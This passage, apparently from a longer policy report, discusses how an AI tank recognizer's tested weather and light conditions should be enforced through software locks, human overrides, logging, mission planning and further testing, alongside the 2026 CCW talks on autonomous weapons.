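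odds of a tank after the alarm = odds before × (share of tanks that raise an alarm / share of tank-free scenes that raise one)

In the team's invented daytime figures, the recognizer raises an alarm for 94% of tanks and 4% of empty fields, a ratio of 23.5. If an officer thinks there is one chance in five of a tank, the odds are 1 to 4 before the alarm and 23.5 to 4 after it, which is a probability of about 85%. Nobody knows the ratio at night. If the recognizer raised an alarm for 40% of both tanks and empty fields, the ratio would be 1, and the alarm should not change the officer's estimate of one in five.

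Using the recognizer at night doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful. A crew may use the alarm only to decide where to look, and then identify the tank through a thermal sight. The legal problem arises when an officer treats an alarm with an unknown error rate as verification.

The team's daytime test also has a legal weakness. It measured false alarms on empty countryside, so the 4% rate (an invented figure) doesn't show how often the system would mistake tractors, buses or ambulances for tanks. The team needs test pictures of civilian vehicles common in the area before anyone relies on an alarm to attack. Even a correctly identified tank may not be a lawful target, since it may be a wreck or its crew may be surrendering.

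### What governments agreed in Geneva

The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries agreed on November 21, 2026 to start work towards an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. A majority wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames their opposition for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

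One existing draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), contains something close to an operational domain. It calls on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, where and for how long the weapon can operate, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself.

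Weather and light aren't on that list, so a weapon could stay inside its permitted square kilometre, finish within its permitted two hours and still meet fog that no tester had photographed. One could argue that the word "anticipate" covers weather and light, because nobody can anticipate what a daylight recognizer will do in fog.

The experts' final report of September 2026 gives that argument less support. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability and reliability, and to design and development. "Reliability" was one of the most useful words in the draft for anyone who wants weapons restricted to tested conditions. The final version kept the principle that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.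 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the experts' chair interpreted the report's description of an autonomous weapon as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair made nearly the same distinction as the American directive. The description includes a system that decides which objects to attack within a class of targets, whereas a formation that the attackers have identified themselves counts as a specific group.

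At the same session, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations, that each state reviews weapons under its own existing obligations, and that nobody has to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, outsiders will have little chance of checking which conditions a weapon's tests covered.

### Assigning the jobs for the tank recognizer

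None of these rules specifies who should sign off on a particular recognizer's domain or who may set that domain aside. The division of responsibility below is invented for the tank team and assumes that its recognizer points out targets to a gunner.

| Job | Person or system responsible | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the domain | head of a separate test unit | list only conditions with a measured error rate; the signature covers one software version |
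| Check the forecast | the unit's weather forecaster | before each shift, name the hours when people must take over |
| Enforce measurable limits | software lock | covers sun height, light, visibility, rain and software version |
| Check for snow and unfamiliar vehicles | operator | inspect the field every hour and report changes |
| Override the lock | company commander | for 30 minutes at a time, with a written reason; only to show possible tanks |
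| Keep the log | software | store pictures, answers, sensor readings, limits and overrides |
| Order a retest | test unit | after a change of camera, software, ground or season, or a failed field check |

The head of the test unit signs off on the conditions in which the recognizer may be used, because the developers want the army to use their product and the commander wants as many hours of use as possible. Everyone else should be able to narrow those conditions but not widen them. If the recognizer hasn't been tested in snow, an operator who notices snow can switch it off at once, but has to ask for a test before using it there, even if they think it would probably work.

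A commander's override changes what appears on the screen, but the recognizer's error rate remains unknown, so the table never permits automatic fire under an override. Directive 3000.09 also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing or the rule that commanders use weapons consistently with their tests.

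The log has to include pictures in which the recognizer found nothing, because the missed tanks are among them. Saving one 2-megabyte picture every 10 seconds takes about 17 gigabytes a day, which fits easily on a small drive. The software should store the limits in force as well as the readings. Otherwise an investigator of a mistaken attack can learn that visibility was 8 kilometres but not whether the recognizer was supposed to be off.

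The unit can't learn the miss rate from the logs alone, so it needs to check the system regularly using tanks whose positions it knows. Suppose it drives its own tanks through the field 50 times on different days, in permitted conditions, and orders a retest after eight or more misses. If the miss rate is still the invented 6%, the chance of an unnecessary retest is about 1%. If the rate has risen to 20%, the check has about an 81% chance of detecting the rise. It would usually fail to detect a smaller rise, such as to 10%, without many more runs. The check also measures the miss rate only for tanks like the unit's own.

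### Weather limits in mission planning

A lock on the recognizer takes effect only after the unit has reached the field. By then it may be too late to send for a thermal sight, so whoever plans the mission also needs to know the weather and light in which the recognizer was tested.

In 2025 the US Air Force tried out AI programs that draw up plans for commanders. The programs worked much faster than people, but Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said that not all of their plans were workable. He gave the example of a sensor that didn't suit the weather. This is one officer's description, without an error rate, and such programs have probably improved since. The mistake is still instructive because it is hard to spot. A planner would immediately reject an order to drive a tank across a lake, but could easily miss that a long plan calls for a daylight camera on a foggy morning.

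One remedy is to give the planning software the same machine-readable list of limits as the runtime monitor, and have it reject any task when the forecast is outside those limits. The list needs a single owner, because if the test unit lowers a range limit from 1,000 metres to 800 and the planning software keeps the old copy, its plans will still leave a 200-metre strip unwatched.

Because forecasts are uncertain, the plan must also include a fallback, and basing its size on the average number of unavailable recognizers can leave too few spares. Suppose ten recognizers watch ten fields in one valley, and the forecast gives a 20% chance of fog. Fog that fills the valley stops all ten at once. If a program sent only two spare thermal sights because two recognizers would be unavailable on average, eight fields would have no working sensor on one such morning in five. The commander must have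 ten spare sights, use patrols to cover the fields without one, or knowingly accept the gap.

### When the enemy chooses the weather

The military objection to such limits is that fighting continues in fog. An army that switches off its recognition systems in bad weather may lose them when it most needs help, and an enemy who learns the limits can wait to attack until conditions fall outside them.

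Armies have often exploited bad weather. Germany timed its Ardennes offensive of December 1944 for weather that would keep Allied aircraft on the ground, and Allied air attacks resumed in strength only when the skies cleared about a week later. In November 2025 Russian troops entered the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk in thick fog, which hampered the drones that would otherwise have found them. Both cases show that an enemy will exploit a sensor's known weakness, though neither involved a software lock.

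A recognizer's average accuracy is a poor guide against an enemy who can choose when to move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recognizer finds 94% of tanks in clear weather, that people with thermal sights find 60% in fog, and that fog covers 10% of the hours. If tanks arrive at random times, the unit finds 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 60% = 90.6% of them. If the enemy waits for fog, the unit finds only 60%. Improving the recognizer's clear-weather rate to 99% wouldn't change that, but improving the thermal search could raise it to 75% if people found 75% of tanks in fog.

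A recognizer that can't find tanks in fog will miss them with or without the lock. If it stays on, the crew may see no tanks marked on the screen and conclude that the field is empty. The lock does give the enemy a new opportunity, because they can trigger it on purpose with smoke. Since the directive requires tests against realistic countermeasures, testers should include smoke and measure how long the crew takes to start searching by other means.

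The objection is strongest for a unit that comes under attack in fog and has nothing better. An untested recognizer might then point out a tank that the crew would have missed, and checking a false alarm takes perhaps a minute. Letting the commander override the lock for that purpose makes sense. The same reasoning doesn't extend to automatic fire, where a false alarm can kill people in a bus. The directive's definition of failure supports taking some risk, since its standard is an acceptable level of unintended engagements, not "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". But nobody can judge whether a level is acceptable without some estimate of it, and there is none for untested fog. The legal duty to verify a target also depends on what is feasible at the time, so a crew under fire may have fewer checks available, but it is still forbidden to attack civilians.

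If the army has other sensors that work in the conditions, using them is better than overriding the restriction. In March 2003, Iraqi units used a sandstorm as cover to move, but American radar aircraft tracked vehicles that cameras couldn't see. A backup sensor also needs to be limited to the conditions in which it was tested, and it has to be near enough to use before the weather clears.

Another possibility is to have people identify the tanks again. They can use information that the recognizer lacks, such as engine noise, radio reports and the known positions of friendly units. However, fog limits their eyesight too, and a crew that has relied on the recognizer all summer may be out of practice. The unit should therefore measure how well its crews find tanks in fog, as it would for a machine, and include some searches without the recognizer in its normal training.

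If fog is common where the unit fights, the lasting solution is to test the recognizer in that fog and widen its domain to include it. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 10% of tanks in fog, the team needs 29 independent trials without a miss. If each foggy morning counts as one trial and one morning in ten is foggy, testing would take about 290 days at a single site, or about 58 days at five sites with separate weather. A recognizer that missed 6% of tanks in fog, as the team's does by day, would pass this test only about one time in six. The team should therefore plan for a longer test that allows a few misses, and if the unit expects a foggy autumn, testing has to start the year before.
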